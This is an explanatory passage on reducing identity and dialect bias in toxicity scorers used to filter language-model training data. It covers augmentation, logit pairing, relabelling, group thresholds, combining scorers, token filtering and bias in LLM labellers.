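Adding harmless examples that contain the affected identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues did, is the repair with the longest track record. Garg and colleagues compared three methods that instead rely on swapping identity terms. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged. Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. Logit pairing keeps the terms but adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier scores a comment and its swapped copy differently.

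| Method | Average gap, listed terms | Average gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logit pairing (strongest penalty) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness gives the two example sentences equal scores, but that isn't enough, because a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still delete both. Logit pairing gives both a low score. None of the methods helped much with terms that weren't on the list, so a developer has to list the terms in advance.

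Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the classifier with the strongest pairing penalty missed more toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular term they used, which the penalty had taught the classifier to ignore.

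The same idea can reduce the blocking of whole topics. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guardrail model, pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and wording but differ in intent. If all the training prompts that mention chlorine gas are harmful, a guardrail can learn to flag the words "chlorine gas". In the pairs, those words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, so the guardrail can't use them to tell the two apart. However, good pairs take effort to write, and a corpus covers far more topics than any set of pairs.

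### Relabelling

Balanced examples don't help if the labels are wrong, as they often are for AAE. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared correcting the labels with methods that leave them unchanged. They trained classifiers on 86,000 tweets from a collection whose labels other researchers had found biased against AAE.

One alternative, debiased training, adds a simple model whose only input is the estimated dialect, to reduce the main classifier's reliance on dialect. Another keeps only the third of tweets hardest for a classifier to label correctly, on the theory that easy examples encourage shortcuts.

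To correct labels, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets into mainstream English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they changed the label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged |
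|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing. On AAE tweets, its advantage over training on the hardest third is only one percentage point. The advantage is clearer on tweets by authors who had stated their race. Relabelling reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 3.7, while training on the hardest third reduced it only to 5.3. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the first relies on test labels with the same bias as the training labels and the second assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

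Most of the gap remained even after relabelling. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic translations in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE. They recommend human translations and annotators who speak the dialect. These labels cost more, but a developer pays for them once and can then score any number of documents.

The methods that don't change the labels also had drawbacks. When the researchers used debiased training to reduce bias against swear words instead of dialect, the classifier flagged 44% of harmless tweets with swear words, down from 65%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

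### Group-specific thresholds and the conflict between fairness goals

If a scorer gives one group's text higher scores, the developer can raise the threshold for that group until the false-positive rates match. This takes little compute and no retraining. But the developer must know which group each document belongs to, and a higher threshold also lets through more harmful text from that group.

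Separate thresholds are easiest to set by language, because software can usually identify the language of a document. For an open model, *Apertus* (2025) trained a toxicity classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. This prevents a scorer that scores one language too high from deleting most of the text in that language. It also removes 5% of each language's documents regardless of how many are harmful. If 1% are harmful, at least four fifths of the deleted documents are harmless, and if 10% are harmful, at least half of the harmful documents remain.

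A developer also has to decide which rate to equalise. Two reasonable goals are an equal false-positive rate, so that each group loses the same share of its harmless text, and equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right for each group. When harm rates differ, these goals conflict. If h is the harmful share of a group's text, then

precision / (1 − precision) = [h / (1 − h)] × [recall / false-positive rate]

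Suppose 1% of the text about group A is harmful and 5% of the text about group B is. If a scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% for both groups, its precision is 31% for A and 70% for B. To raise A's precision to match B's without changing recall, the developer would have to cut A's false-positive rate to 0.38%. Filtering would then remove harmless text about group B at about five times the rate for group A.

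Both rates can be equal only if recall differs by the same factor of about five, for example 90% for A and 17% for B. The developer would then miss most of the harmful text about B. A scorer with no false positives would avoid the conflict, but none exists.

The false-positive rate seems the better metric for a filter, because it is the share of a group's harmless text that the filter removes. Precision matters more for tags, because it is the probability that text marked with a "bad" token is harmful.

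### Combining scorers

A developer can reduce false positives by flagging a document only when two scorers both rate it harmful. Suppose the scorers' errors are independent, and each has a false-positive rate of 2% and a recall of 90%. The combined false-positive rate is then 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, and the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The developer loses some recall but gains a lot of precision.

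In practice, scorers often make the same mistakes. If two scorers wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless text, their combined false positive rate can't fall below 1%, which is 25 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Scorers trained on the same Jigsaw comments are especially likely to share errors.

Models from different companies also share errors. Wang and Song tested models from four Chinese developers and found 26 HateCheck sentences that all four misclassified. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have misclassified only about 2.7 sentences. Of the 26 sentences, 24 were insults to individuals or unprotected groups, which the models labeled as hate speech but HateCheck's definition excludes. Adding a fifth model that applies the same broad definition of hate speech would not correct such errors.

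### An "unsure" tag

Conditional training could use a third control token for text that the scorer can't judge with confidence. Harmless sentences with middling scores would then not teach the model what "bad" text looks like. Leaving such sentences untagged would have a similar effect. No published study seems to have tested either option on a group whose writing the scorers misjudge.

An "unsure" tag depends on scorers being less confident when they are wrong. Wang and Song asked their models for a confidence level with each label. For GLM, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 93% of the time. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the figure was 78%, and 84% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. The tag would have caught few of those errors. The models' confidence in their errors also did not differ between groups, so the tag would not single out biased errors.

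Even a well-placed tag would solve only part of the problem. If many sentences in a dialect are marked "unsure", they are missing from the text that follows "good", so a model that starts each answer with "good" would still use the dialect less often than it appears in the training data.

### Reweighting and rewriting

Reweighting reduces the harm from a scorer's mistakes, because wrongly flagged text loses only part of its influence. Suppose harmless sentences in a dialect score 0.3 and other harmless sentences score 0.05. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would delete all the dialect sentences. With reward-weighted regression and β = 1, the two groups would get weights of 0.74 and 0.95, so the dialect would lose about 22% of its influence relative to the other text. With β = 0.1, it would lose 92%, which is close to deletion. A high β also preserves much of the influence of real abuse. No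 study seems to have measured whether reweighting reduces gaps between groups.

Rewriting keeps the content of a flagged text but changes its wording. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on a small pretraining corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. When Llama 3.3 rewrote those sentences, the model trained on the corpus performed slightly better, but its social bias fell surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally without reducing bias as much.

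That last comparison is the control missing from Welbl and colleagues' experiment, and it suggests that the smaller corpus caused the loss of performance. However, the models were very small, and the reported results don't separate correctly flagged sentences from wrongly flagged ones. Rewriting could also be a poor remedy for dialect bias. If a scorer wrongly flags a sentence in AAE, the rewriting model will probably turn it into mainstream English, so the corpus will keep the sentence's meaning but lose its dialect.

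### Filtering single tokens

Filtering text in smaller units limits how much harmless text each wrong flag removes. Rathi and Radford went furthest, filtering single tokens. They targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and didn't test toxicity filtering.

Researchers trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens and filtered them in two ways. Loss masking keeps a marked token as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

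When the two methods produced the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the model's predictions of biology papers than document filtering did. The effect of token filtering also grew with scale. A model trained on unfiltered text would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects.

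When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, which catches nearly all the medical tokens along with many others, and training a larger model, which can learn the other subjects from what remains. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for each token.

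These results may not carry over to a biased toxicity scorer. Lowering the threshold would delete more harmless text about the groups the scorer penalises, and a rare dialect might not have enough text left for a larger model to learn from. Toxicity is also harder to locate in single tokens than medical content, because a medical term is medical in most sentences, while a hint that certain families ruined a street may contain no objectionable words.

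Loss masking could be useful for text that scorers misjudge. A model that reads a dialect as context, but is rarely trained to predict it, might learn to understand the dialect better than if a filter had removed that text. The model would probably still write the dialect badly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether strong language models remove the bias

Many developers now train small classifiers on labels from a large language model. The large model can use context that a comment classifier ignores, so its labels should contain fewer errors caused by single words.

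On HateCheck, all four of Wang and Song's models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. Even MiniMax, which had particular trouble with sentences that quote hate to condemn it, correctly labeled 84% of them harmless, compared with Perspective's 16% in 2020. Most differences in false positives between groups also disappeared on matched templates. But HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training.

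The same models missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups. On identical templates, the gap was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. A filter based on such labels would leave more hostility towards women in the corpus.

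Giving the models the definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly help. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

Dialect bias also persists. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged 20 messages written in both mainstream English and African American English (AAE), with the same meaning. Eighteen models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 judged the AAE versions to be angry more often.

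Törnberg used only twenty pairs and made them by adding documented features of AAE to each text, so the size of the gap may differ for natural writing. The models all judged the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 separate tests would be. But it still suggests that switching to another company's model is unlikely to solve the problem.

Some errors are unrelated to identity or dialect. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged harmless comments far more often when they contained "you". The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that such biases tend to go in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so averaging over several prompts may not cancel them.

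*ToxiFrench* (2025), which covers French comments, argues that developers can trust language models' "non-toxic" labels because the models over-predict toxicity. But fewer than 5% of the comments in its dataset are toxic, so a system that labeled every comment non-toxic would be right more than 95% of the time. Trusting these labels is also risky when hostility is subtle, as Hy4's errors about women show.

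A developer could try telling the labelling model which dialect a text is in, since human raters called fewer African American English tweets offensive when they knew the dialect. This may fail as the definition did, so the developer has reason to test it on matched pairs first. If the model still labels the two dialects differently, the small classifier will learn that difference and apply it to the whole corpus.
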